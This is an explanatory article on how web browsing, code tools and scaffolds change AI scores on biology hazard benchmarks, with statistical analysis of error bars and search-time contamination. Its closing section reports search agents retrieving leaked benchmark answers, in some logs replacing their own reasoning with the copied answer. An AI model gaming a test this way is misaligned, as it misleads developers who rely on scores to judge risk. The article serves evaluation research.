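# How web browsing and tool access change scores on biology hazard benchmarks

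## The benchmarks, and what testing with tools means

Biology hazard benchmarks are sets of test questions that AI developers and outside testers use to estimate how much a language model could help someone cause biological harm. Most of the questions look harmless and deal with failed experiments, faulty laboratory instructions and facts that a working virologist would know. Testers use the scores as a proxy for abilities that they can't safely or cheaply measure directly. Developers run these benchmarks before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests.

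A score depends on both the model and how the tester runs the test. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of virology troubleshooting questions correctly from memory, then 50% of the same questions when connected to a search engine. A developer that had decided to add safeguards at 45% would add them after the second run but not the first. Both scores are correct, but each applies to one configuration, meaning the full set-up of the test, including the tools, the prompt, the time allowed and the safety training in force. The 40% is the no-tool score, and the ten-point difference between the runs is the tool effect.

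### What a question looks like

In an invented example of the usual form, a student uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the routine method for copying a stretch of DNA, to copy a gene from a tomato leaf. The gel that should show the product is blank. A control tube with the same enzyme, primers and machine, but with DNA known to work, gives a bright band. The test-taker chooses from a list which cause could explain the blank gel.

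- The enzyme has lost its activity.
- Something from the leaf is blocking the reaction.
- The tomato's DNA differs at the spot where a primer should attach.
- The machine never reached the right temperature.
- The tube holds too little leaf DNA.

The working control rules out the enzyme and the machine, but not the other three explanations. In a multi-select test, the model has to pick every correct statement. With five options, if only the exact set earns credit, a blind guess succeeds one time in 32, compared with one in five for ordinary multiple choice. In an open-ended version, the model sees no options and writes out what went wrong, and a grader (often another model) compares the answer with a key or a rubric.

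The format matters because some models are good at guessing. Rodriques (2024) introduced a large set of multiple-choice biology questions in *LAB-Bench* and warned that models could beat chance by eliminating unlikely options, without knowing how to work out the answer.

### The benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes up more than any other benchmark in arguments about risk. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 multimodal, multi-select questions are about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Ho and Berg (2025) compare developers' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and rate the VCT well above the alternatives, because it aims to test tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) and its questions are meant to have no answer on the internet.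 Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22%. An obvious limit, which SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) acknowledges in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, is that each question is a single exchange with no follow-up.

"VCT score" can refer to several sets of questions. OpenAI long used an earlier set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes VCT as the updated version of that test. It uses only the 101 VCT questions that need no image, because the OpenAI model it studied could not process images.

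ProtocolQA tests a related skill. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with an error added, describes the bad result and asks what to fix. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which it describes as harder and more realistic in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Wallace and colleagues report that an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54% on that version. Ho and Berg criticise the original version because a person planning harm could simply read the correct protocol, so it is unclear what spotting the added error proves. ProtocolQA is also awkward for testing with a browser, since the model can read the correct protocol too.

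Two other benchmarks test similar skills. In BioLP-bench, by Igor Ivanov, models find and correct mistakes in common laboratory protocols and give short written answers. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that cannot be found online. Scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols they had used themselves, then added three questions about plausible mistakes to each, for a total of 156 questions on 52 protocols.

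OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, is an unpublished multiple-choice test. Its questions span the five stages of creating a biological threat. Some answers are meant to be available only to people who track down a paper's authors or know others in the field, and some only to people who have tried the procedure. The answer experts choose most often is correct on 80% of the questions. If the answers really aren't written down anywhere, a search engine should raise scores only slightly, which makes the set a useful check on claims about browsing.

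The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by contrast, tests knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Its makers wanted a public way to measure "unlearning", the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. They could not safely publish the hazardous knowledge itself, so they wrote questions on its precursors, neighbours and components, and removed sensitive material before release, as *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains. Ho and Berg think many of the questions read like a science quiz.

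LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, was never a hazard test at all. It measures usefulness to working biologists, and developers borrowed parts of it. Its 2,457 multiple-choice questions fall into eight groups:

- finding results in papers (LitQA2)
- finding material in papers' supplements (SuppQA)
- looking things up in databases (DbQA)
- handling DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA)
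- reading figures (FigQA)
- reading tables (TableQA)
- protocols (ProtocolQA, described above)
- 41 long Cloning Scenarios, which plan the assembly of DNA and would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes each

FutureHouse kept a fifth of LAB-Bench's questions private to detect models that had been trained on the rest. The benchmark's successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has about 1,900 tasks, mostly in more realistic settings. For example, a model may have to find the right paper before it can read the figure.

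SecureBio also has three unpublished question sets. Its *2025 in Review* says they are meant to test capabilities that matter for real misuse, beyond textbook knowledge. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers what a person needs to know to work with particular pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. Both are text-only and multiple-response. World-Class Biology (WCB) instead has 70 open-ended questions, graded against rubrics, on points that only a handful of specialists in the world would know.

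### Four kinds of tool

"With tools" can mean at least four things, and they help in different ways.

Search, or browsing, lets a model look up facts, such as which compounds in tomato leaves interfere with PCR, and check a half-remembered number before using it. OpenAI's deep research system, released in February 2025, can search, click, scroll and read files, and it adjusts its search based on what it finds. Search helps less with reasoning. A troubleshooting guide will list a dozen causes of a blank gel, but the model still has to notice that the control rules some of them out. In LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues found that search helped models reach papers, patents and trial records, but that models still couldn't get much of the information inside figures, supplements and specialised databases.

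Language models handle long strings of letters, such as DNA sequences, unreliably. A model that can run a few lines of Python can accurately count bases, compare a primer with its target, or work out a reaction rate. It can also test its own answer by proposing a primer, running the comparison, and trying again if the match fails. Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped most on this kind of calculation, and that differences between models shrank once all of them had tools. They named code only as the likely cause of the gain on sequence tasks, because their runs with tools offered search and code together. Many published comparisons also combine the two, which makes their separate effects hard to identify.

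Specialised biology software can design DNA, predict the shape of a protein and estimate the effect of a mutation, which neither a web page nor a short script can do. The choice of software matters in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents (models that work through a job in many steps). Its tasks can largely be solved by writing code, though for some of them an expert would more naturally use a dedicated DNA design program. When a model uses such software, part of its score is due to the software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses this in one of the company's newer tests by reporting the score of a simple baseline, built on a freely available protein model, next to the language model's score.

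A scaffold is the program around the model. It can give the model tools, keep notes between steps, allow repeated attempts, or split a job among several copies of the model. A scaffold adds no biological knowledge, but it may still raise a score, for example by having the model answer five times and taking the most common answer, or by having it reread its work. When SecureBio tested a mid-2026 OpenAI model, it ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the scores without Codex in a footnote.

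Commercial products combine these tools. The 2025 ChatGPT agent, for instance, had a visual browser, a terminal for running code and connections to a user's files. A tool effect measured on such a product is the combined effect of all its tools.

Refusals can obscure the effect of tools on scores. If a model refuses more often with a browser than without one, the raw difference between the two scores reflects its willingness to answer as well as its ability. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in HPCT and MBCT but did very well on the ones they answered. Testers can leave refused questions out of the calculation or test a helpful-only model, an internal version that does not refuse.

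### Two opposed hypotheses

The understatement hypothesis is that no-tool scores are too low. People use models inside products that search and run code, so a test without those tools measures something nobody will use. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) partly supports this view. It describes even the company's full tests, with and without browsing, as a lower bound on what its models might do, because better prompting, longer runs or a different scaffold could draw out better performance (testers call this elicitation). When LAB-Bench was first run, the human experts could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Rodriques said at the time that he expected models to improve a good deal on several subsets once they had the right tools.

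The look-up hypothesis holds that with-tool scores are too high because a model can find the answer key instead of working out the answers. OpenAI also makes this point in the same document. It argues that keeping test questions out of the training data no longer prevents contamination, because a browsing model can find the answers during the test. Its remedies are to block websites that hold answers and to build new test sets that have never been online.

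The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because "looking it up" covers two different acts. One is reading the scientific literature. A person planning harm could have a model do this too, so it belongs in any estimate of how much help the model offers. The other is finding the published answer to a test question. Real experiments don't come with one, so points earned this way don't measure risk. When both happen in a single run, the score with tools overstates the model's skill, but the score without tools still understates what the product can do.

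Held-out sets offer a rough way to tell whether a model is looking up solutions or learning from ordinary sources, because their questions have never been published and there is no answer key to find. If browsing raises scores on ProtocolQA but barely changes them on the held-out TroubleshootingBench, the model is likely looking up solutions. If it raises both by similar amounts, the model is probably learning something useful from ordinary sources. The comparison is imperfect because held-out sets also tend to ask for knowledge that is harder to find anywhere.

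Scores with tools are also harder to interpret because users have search engines. Uplift is how much better someone does with the model than with their other resources alone, so a fact that the model finds on the first page of search results raises its score but adds almost no uplift.

### Why developers treat the scores as evidence of risk

Developers care about these scores because their own policies tie safeguards to capability. A model reaches the "High" level for biology in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 is a stricter set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological weapons.

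Both thresholds concern what would happen if real people tried, and neither mentions a test score. The direct way to find out is a laboratory trial, which is slow and expensive. Question sets are cheap, and a developer can rerun them on every model. Ho and Berg note that they are also the only kind of test whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies. By their count, in June 2025 benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

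No company has said that a given score is enough to determine a model's risk. OpenAI uses scores as "indicators". When a result reaches or nears a set level, an internal Safety Advisory Group looks further and decides. On TroubleshootingBench, that level is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Companies' decisions lean towards caution. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while saying in the product's system card that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic turned on its Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule the risk out.

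Whether a model is tested with tools matters most when the score is used to rule out risk. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because real laboratory work involves so much that no question set captures. If they are right, a no-tool score that is too low misleads developers when they rely on benchmarks most, to show that a model is safe to release. An inflated with-tool score leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delay. *The WMDP Benchmark* was built around lowering scores through unlearning, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cautions that a lower score after unlearning does not show that the dangerous ability has gone.

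### Which tests still have room

Several of these benchmarks are now nearly saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the tests are barely useful for comparing them. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by mid-2025, and the 2026 sources agree about LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues cite several subsets near saturation or above human level, including the Cloning Scenarios. The human score on the Cloning Scenarios may be too low, though, because many of the experts did not think the questions were worth their time. On LABBench2 the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower, and database lookup remained among the hardest tasks even with tools.

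OpenAI said in September 2026 that TroubleshootingBench may also be approaching saturation, and that it might retire the test. Saturation here seems to mean that the test is no longer useful as a warning line, because models now comfortably exceed the expert threshold. Scores are still well below 100%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals.

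Models have also passed human experts on SecureBio's four test sets without reaching the ceiling. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four in mid-2026, but the highest VCT score SecureBio had recorded by September was 58%, and recent OpenAI models scored roughly 60% to 68% on HPCT, MBCT and WCB. Models have even more room to improve on the newest tests, which involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI reported Astra's results on four of these, three of them based on unpublished data, and Astra fell short of the company's provisional threshold on every one.

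Saturation also limits how much tools can raise a score. A model that scores 92% from memory can gain at most eight points from search, so a small difference on WMDP or an old LAB-Bench subset is weak evidence that tools add little. The effect is easier to measure on benchmarks where scores have room to rise and nobody has posted the answers online, which for now are mostly SecureBio's.

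## The same model with search on and off: virology, protocol and tacit-knowledge questions

The most direct way to measure how browsing affects scores is to give one model the same questions with and without a browser. Most public results of this kind for biology come from three system cards that OpenAI published in 2025, covering deep research (February), o3 and o4-mini (April), and ChatGPT agent (July).

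Newer models have since overtaken all of these. OpenAI's page for the o3 card now carries a notice that the system is no longer in production. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52% on the VCT for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, eight points above o3's score. SecureBio did not compare GPT-5.5 with and without search, so its result doesn't show whether the effect of tools has changed. The 2025 figures are best read as evidence of how much a browser added to the scores of that year's models.

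### What OpenAI reported

| Model | Question set | Questions | With browsing | Without browsing | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 28% | 27% | +1 point |
| Deep research | BioLP-bench | 800 | not stated | not stated | +2 points |
| Deep research | WMDP biology | 1,520 | 90% | 87% | +3 points |
| Deep research | Tacit knowledge | not stated | 72% (see below) | 68% (see below) | +4 points |
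| Deep research | Virology, single-select | 350 | 55% | in a chart only | a gain, size not stated |
| o3 | Tacit knowledge | not stated | not stated | not stated | +7 points |
| o4-mini | Tacit knowledge | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |
| ChatGPT agent | Tacit knowledge | not stated | not stated | not stated | "some uplift" |

Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing. OpenAI tested both the version it launched and a research version without the launch safety training. The deep research rows describe the launched version, except for tacit knowledge, where OpenAI does not specify which version it tested. For BioLP-bench, OpenAI gives the size of the difference between scores with and without browsing, but not its direction. Browsing presumably raised the score, because OpenAI lists the launched version with browsing among the top scorers.

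OpenAI's account of the tacit-knowledge scores is inconsistent. It says that deep research "with and without browsing" scored 68% and 72%, which, read in order, means browsing lowered the score by four points. A few sentences later, it reports a 4% uplift from browsing. The two scores are most likely in the wrong order, so the table assumes 72% with browsing and 68% without.

OpenAI says that browsing improved the virology score because the model found useful information online. The question set is held out, so there were no answers to find. The text doesn't say how large the improvement was, and the no-browsing score appears only in a chart. With browsing on, the launched version scored 55% and the research version 62%. That seven-point gap is larger than any browsing effect that OpenAI quantifies for deep research's biology tests. Refusals probably account for some of the gap, but the research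 version also had different post-training, so they may not explain all of it. Comparing the research version's 62% with another model's no-browsing score would therefore overstate the effect of browsing.

In the April card, OpenAI (2025) found that browsing raised o3's score on the tacit-knowledge set by seven points but did not raise the score of o4-mini, the smaller model. Seven points is a large gain on questions whose answers are supposed to be hard to find in writing. Some of the answers may be on the web after all, in a forum thread or the methods section of an old paper, or o3 may have worked longer on each question when it had a browser. The o4-mini result is also a little odd, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that smaller models know less about the world, and a model that knows less should have more to gain from looking things up. o4-mini may have been worse at recognising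 useful pages. OpenAI does not explain either result, and chance could account for much of the difference between them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mostly compares ChatGPT agent, which has a built-in browser, with earlier models rather than with the same model without browsing. A helpful-only version with browsing scored no higher than its predecessors on the 350 virology questions. It scored highest on open-ended ProtocolQA, but below the median expert's 42%, and OpenAI had by then revised the earlier o3 score downwards. On tacit knowledge, OpenAI reports "some uplift" from browsing but gives no figure. Only this last result compares the same model with and without browsing. The virology result is some evidence against a large benefit from browsing, which should have put the agent ahead of older models that OpenAI had tested without a browser. But the agent was also trained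 differently from those models, and a loss from one change could have cancelled a gain from the other.

### Small effects from a tool that works

None of these gains is large, but a poor browsing tool is not the reason, because browsing helped o3 far more on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions from outside biology. The model answered 49% of them correctly without browsing, according to the April card, and 95% with browsing, according to OpenAI's July card. That is a gain of 46 points, compared with seven on tacit knowledge.

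The difference presumably comes from how much of the answer can be looked up. The answer to a SimpleQA question is on a web page, and the model only has to find it. A virology troubleshooting question is about a particular failed experiment that no web page describes, so the model has to work out most of the answer by reasoning rather than by searching.

WMDP is the exception, since many of its questions do ask for facts. Browsing added few points there because deep research already scored 87% without a browser, about the same as the 86% that OpenAI reports for o1 and o3-mini. Browsing still cut its errors by nearly a quarter, from 13% of questions to 10%.

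The ProtocolQA result is harder to explain. The model's score could have risen by up to 73 points, and the model could in principle look up the correct protocols, so one would expect a clear gain from either legitimate research or contamination. OpenAI takes the one-point difference as evidence that contamination had little impact. That seems right, but it is equally evidence that browsing provided little legitimate help. Perhaps the model rarely found the original protocol, or found it but didn't connect the altered step with the bad result in the question. The first thing to establish, however, is whether the test could have detected a gain.

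### How big a gap has to be

If someone wrote another 108 protocol questions of the same average difficulty, the same model would be unlikely to score exactly 28% again, because the new set might happen to include more or fewer questions it can answer. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation in the score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For questions marked simply right or wrong, with one attempt at each, the standard error of a score is

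SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For ProtocolQA, p is 0.28 and n is 108. The product 0.28 × 0.72 is 0.2016, dividing by 108 gives 0.00187, and the square root is 0.043. So the standard error is about 4.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which here means from about 20% to 36%.

A tool effect is a difference between two scores, and each has its own error. If the two runs had used different questions, the errors would combine as

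SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

which comes to about 6.1 points for ProtocolQA. That is too pessimistic, because both runs used the same questions. If the set happened to be unusually hard, it was hard for both runs, and that part of the luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes advantage of this. For each question, record +1 if only the browsing run got it right, −1 if only the other run did, and 0 if the two runs agreed. The average of these numbers is the tool effect, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. The same result follows from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the runs' question-by-question scores:

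SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

The more the two runs agree about which questions are easy, the larger r is and the smaller the error.

OpenAI's cards include neither question-by-question results nor r, so an outsider can't do this calculation exactly, but the error can be estimated reasonably well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score, which corresponds to r of about 0.5 in the formula above. By this rule, the error on the ProtocolQA difference is again about 4.3 points. The observed one-point gap is less than a quarter of that, and would have to reach roughly 8.5 points to pass the conventional test of significance.

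On a 108-question test, a one-point gain is about one question. Browsing might have fixed twelve answers and spoiled eleven, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points, or fixed two and spoiled one, which gives 1.6 points. In both cases the gain is smaller than the standard error, so it isn't evidence that browsing helped. With a single attempt at each question, the smallest result that would be significant at the 5% level in an exact test is six answers fixed and none spoiled, a gain of 5.6 points.

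Averaging over many attempts at each question makes smaller differences detectable, because it removes most of the error that arises when a model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. In Wang's example of a 164-question coding test with a score of 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points if the comparison is unpaired, 8 points if it is paired, and 2 to 4 points if it is paired and averaged over many attempts. Scaled to ProtocolQA's 108 questions and lower score, that last range becomes roughly 2 to 4.5 points, so even a very careful version of OpenAI's test would probably have missed a one-point effect.

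By Wang's rule, the ProtocolQA result is consistent with anything from a seven-point loss to a nine-point gain from browsing, so it does not show that browsing is useless for protocol questions.

The other rows vary considerably in how strong their evidence is, and WMDP's is statistically the strongest. With 1,520 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so a three-point gain is almost certainly not due to chance. However, WMDP is a published test that OpenAI itself considers contaminated, and scores on it have little room to improve.

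BioLP-bench has 800 questions, but they come from only 11 laboratory protocols. A model that knows one protocol well will tend to do well on every question about it, so the questions are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, already nearly the size of the two-point gap. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters and found that the corrected error on a popular reading test was three times the naive one. The size of the correction for BioLP-bench is unknown, but any increase in the standard error would put the two-point gap well within the noise.

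OpenAI does not give the number of tacit-knowledge questions in any of the three cards, but Wang's rule can again be used to estimate how many each gain would need to be significant. At a score near 70%, o3's seven-point gain would need at least about 165 questions, and deep research's four-point gain would need about 500. Custom sets written by specialists seldom have 500 questions, so the four-point gain is probably within the range of chance. The seven-point gain may or may not be.

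Most of these results are too weak individually to establish that browsing helped, but together they are somewhat stronger evidence. If the tacit-knowledge scores are indeed in the wrong order, the deep research results differ in the same direction on all five question sets. That would happen only one time in sixteen if browsing had no effect. The most natural reading is a small real gain of a few points. The pattern does not support the look-up hypothesis. If the model were mostly finding answer keys, its gains should have been larger on ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and WMDP, which had been published in some form, than on the tacit-knowledge set, which had not. The reported gain was instead larger on the tacit-knowledge set, though the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

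### Confidence intervals that leave out the questions

OpenAI calculates 95% confidence intervals for its scores, but they measure something narrower than the arithmetic above does.

OpenAI runs the model several times on each question, then calculates a bootstrap interval by repeatedly drawing at random from those attempts and recalculating the score. Because the questions stay fixed, the interval shows how much the score would vary if the same model took the same test again, but not how much it would vary on another set of equally good questions.

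Miller's framework makes the missing part explicit. With K attempts per question, the variance of a score is

Var(score) = ( V + W/K ) / n

where V measures how much questions differ in difficulty for the model, and W measures how much the model's answers vary on a given question. OpenAI's method captures only the W part. In one of Miller's examples, difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W equal to 1/6. Apply that to a 108-question test with ten attempts per question. The full standard error is 3.0 points, but the attempts alone account for only 1.2. An honest interval would be about six points either way, and the reported one would be about two and a half.

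More attempts make the discrepancy worse. As K grows, the W part shrinks towards zero and the reported interval narrows with it, but the uncertainty from the choice of questions doesn't change. If a model always gets the same 30 of 108 questions right and the other 78 wrong, resampling its attempts produces 27.8% every time, and the interval has zero width.

OpenAI warns in all three cards that the method can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets, and that the intervals can be too narrow when the model nearly always passes or fails a question.

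SecureBio follows the same practice as OpenAI. It reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from ten or more runs. A margin that small can only reflect variation between runs. Including the uncertainty from the choice of 322 questions would raise the standard error to about two points.

The narrow interval is sometimes the right one. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are all published, where only a candidate's performance on those questions matters. Hazard benchmarks are different because developers want to know how well a model would diagnose a faulty protocol that a user brings to it, not just the 108 in the benchmark. For that purpose, the choice of questions is a real source of error.

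Wang also found that in paired comparisons between models, variation in the model's answers usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions did, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. An interval based on attempts is therefore a better guide to whether browsing raised a model's score than to whether the model has passed an expert's score. Even so, the choice of questions may matter more than usual here, because a browser may do nothing for most questions and help a great deal with the few whose answer depends on one obscure paper. The measured effect would then depend heavily on how many such questions the test includes.

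### SecureBio's questions for ChatGPT agent

SecureBio looked for that kind of question in July 2025. Eight members of its AI group tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI published their findings in the agent's system card. The testers worked by hand in the ChatGPT interface, so they could ask only a few questions and had to choose them carefully.

The test used "hard" and "control" questions. A hard question was one that o3 had answered correctly at most three times in ten runs. A control question was one that o3 and other leading models always got right, with some exceptions on the VCT. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly, which guards against faulty answer keys. The hard questions tested whether the agent could answer what o3 usually got wrong, and the controls checked that it could still answer what o3 got right.

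| Test | Questions asked | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15 hard, 10 control | Answered the controls and failed the hard questions, much like o3 |
| HPCT | 5 hard, 5 control | Scored below o3, after a change in how the agent worked |
| MBCT | 5 hard, 5 control | Scored below o3, after the same change |
| World-Class Biology | 10 that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

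The agent gained nothing on the VCT questions but did more than twice as well as o3 on World-Class Biology, which fits how the questions were chosen. VCT questions are meant to have no answer online, whereas SecureBio picked World-Class Biology questions whose answer appears in a single publication or has to be pieced together from a specific few. From its work as a whole, SecureBio judged the agent to be roughly at o3's level on tasks that don't benefit much from finding and analysing several sources, and better on tasks that do. Two of its virologists, who spent about ten hours questioning the agent, also found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and made obscure publications easier to reach.

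The agent's failure on all 15 hard questions rules out a big improvement from browsing, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one. If browsing had raised the agent's success rate on such questions to one in five, it would have failed all 15 only about 4% of the time. At one in ten, it would still have failed them all about 21% of the time.

The World-Class Biology result is suggestive, and about as strong as ten questions allow. If the agent were no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right about one time in twenty. In a larger set of results, we would expect a result like this by luck now and then.

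The comparison is weaker still because SecureBio picked questions on which o3 had done badly, and some of o3's bad results will have been bad luck. A question that o3 answers correctly half the time still has about a 17% chance of producing three or fewer successes in ten runs, and so of counting as hard. On such questions, a new model of equal ability, or o3 itself in a fresh set of runs, will tend to score higher, an effect known as regression to the mean. If o3's average of 1.5 comes from the same ten runs that SecureBio used to pick the questions, which seems likely, then it understates what o3 can do, and part of the agent's lead is due to how the questions were selected. A fresh set of o3 runs on the same ten questions would have removed the problem with little extra work.

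Regression to the mean can't explain the VCT result, since it would have raised the agent's score and the agent still failed. The test's weakness is that it left out the questions o3 gets right some of the time, where a little extra information would be most likely to change the answer. The hard questions were nearly impossible for o3, and it was certain to get most of the controls right. SecureBio chose this design because it wanted to know whether the agent could do new things. That is sensible for a safety test, but it doesn't measure how much browsing raises the average score.

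These results compare two products, not one model with search on and off. ChatGPT agent and o3 are separate models from the same family. The agent had code execution as well as a browser, and OpenAI does not specify which tools o3 had in SecureBio's runs. The case for crediting the browser is that the gain appeared on the questions that needed one.

The agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it on HPCT and MBCT. It had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but it began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. The agent lost thinking time as well as searches, and either loss could have lowered the scores, so the drop doesn't show how much the tools had helped. With only ten questions from each test, the size of the drop is not worth interpreting.

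The episode matters for anyone who tests a live product. The configuration SecureBio was testing had changed, although the product name, the interface and, as far as SecureBio could tell, the available tools were the same. It noticed because its testers were reading the agent's output by hand. An automated run that recorded only final answers would have reported a weak score for "ChatGPT agent with browsing" even though the agent had hardly browsed.

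### One right option, or all of them

A test's answer format can also cause it to miss an improvement. OpenAI's cards for deep research and o3 use a single-select version of SecureBio's virology questions, in which the model picks one option, while SecureBio recommends the multi-select format for the VCT.

Whether o3 appeared better than its predecessor, o1, at virology troubleshooting depended on the question format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that both models scored 59% in OpenAI's single-select test. When SecureBio gave them the multi-select version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

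A simplified example shows how this can happen. If each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently, it must be right about 81% of statements to get the whole set right 35% of the time (0.81^5 ≈ 0.35), and about 85% to get it right 44% of the time. A four-point difference in accuracy on statements becomes a nine-point difference in the score. Single-select questions don't magnify differences this way, because the model only has to pick the most plausible option, and uncertainty about the others doesn't lower its score.

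Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated. That may partly explain the result, but the ceiling can't be exactly 59%, because deep research without its safety training had already scored 62% in the same format with a browser. Ordinary error also plays a part. With 350 questions, two equal scores are consistent with a true gap of about five points in either direction, so o3 may have been somewhat better on the single-select test too. The two tests also differed in more than format, since OpenAI was still using the older 350-question set. The nine-point gap on the multi-select version is harder to attribute to chance, because it is about three standard errors by Wang's rule.

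Human scores also vary with the format. OpenAI gives an average human baseline of 40% for its virology test, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on the multi-select VCT. A score of 45% would be slightly above the human baseline on OpenAI's test and about twice the expert average on the VCT.

This weakens the evidence that browsing adds little on virology. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on the 350 questions, but o3 had scored no higher than o1 on those questions either, even though o3 turned out to be clearly better. A browser might well help a model check the third and fourth statements in a list after it has settled on the first, but that help would not raise its score on a single-select test. To find out, a tester would have to run one model on the full multi-select VCT many times, with search on and then off, and publish the results for each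 question.

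## When browsing finds the answers

A model with a browser can look up knowledge it lacks, or it can find the answer itself. In an invented example in the style of ProtocolQA, the question-writer starts with a published protocol for extracting DNA from strawberries, which uses 70% ethanol to wash the DNA pellet. The question-writer changes the ethanol to water, reports that almost no DNA remained at the end, and asks what to fix. A model working from memory has to know that DNA dissolves in water but not in strong ethanol, and infer that the wash carried the DNA away. A model with a browser can get full marks without knowing anything about DNA, by searching for a phrase from the protocol, opening the original page and reporting the line that differs.

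The model may also find the test itself. FutureHouse published most of LAB-Bench, and OpenAI's open-ended questions are rewrites of the published multiple-choice ones, so a copy of the dataset would contain the answers in slightly different words. Or the model may find a discussion of the test, such as a paper that prints sample questions or a forum thread about a question people think is faulty.

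### How often it happens

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents on general benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, each agent retrieved a copy of the dataset for about 3.4% of the questions. The original was behind an access gate, but other users had uploaded open copies to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In some logs, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset, and used that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole test was about half a point.

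The problem can be much larger on older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks and inspected its searches. The agent opened a page containing both question and answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a benchmark drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. It got about 95% of those questions right. Search raised its overall MedMCQA score from 72% to 87%. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, leaked answers account for roughly five of those fifteen points.

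Their headline figure, score inflation of up to 4%, is less convincing. It comes from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the agent found the answers to only three, which could raise the score by two points at most. The 4% appears to be the gap between the score on all 149 questions and the score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related page came up, and those 77 may simply have been harder.

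Biology hazard benchmarks are probably closer to Humanity's Last Exam than to MedMCQA, since exam-preparation companies don't copy their questions across the web. ProtocolQA is a special case because its source material was online before the test existed.

### The original protocol is the hard case

Published definitions disagree about whether opening the original protocol counts as contamination. It falls somewhere between reading about how DNA behaves in ethanol, which is part of the ability testers want to measure, and reading the answer key. Han and colleagues count a page as contamination only if it derives from the test set, so the strawberry protocol, which came first, wouldn't count. Wang and colleagues do count pages that contain the passage a question was built from, though they treat this as less serious than finding the answer. OpenAI takes the stricter view in practice. Wallace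 and colleagues blocked protocols.io, a site where scientists share laboratory protocols, to stop models from cheating on ProtocolQA.

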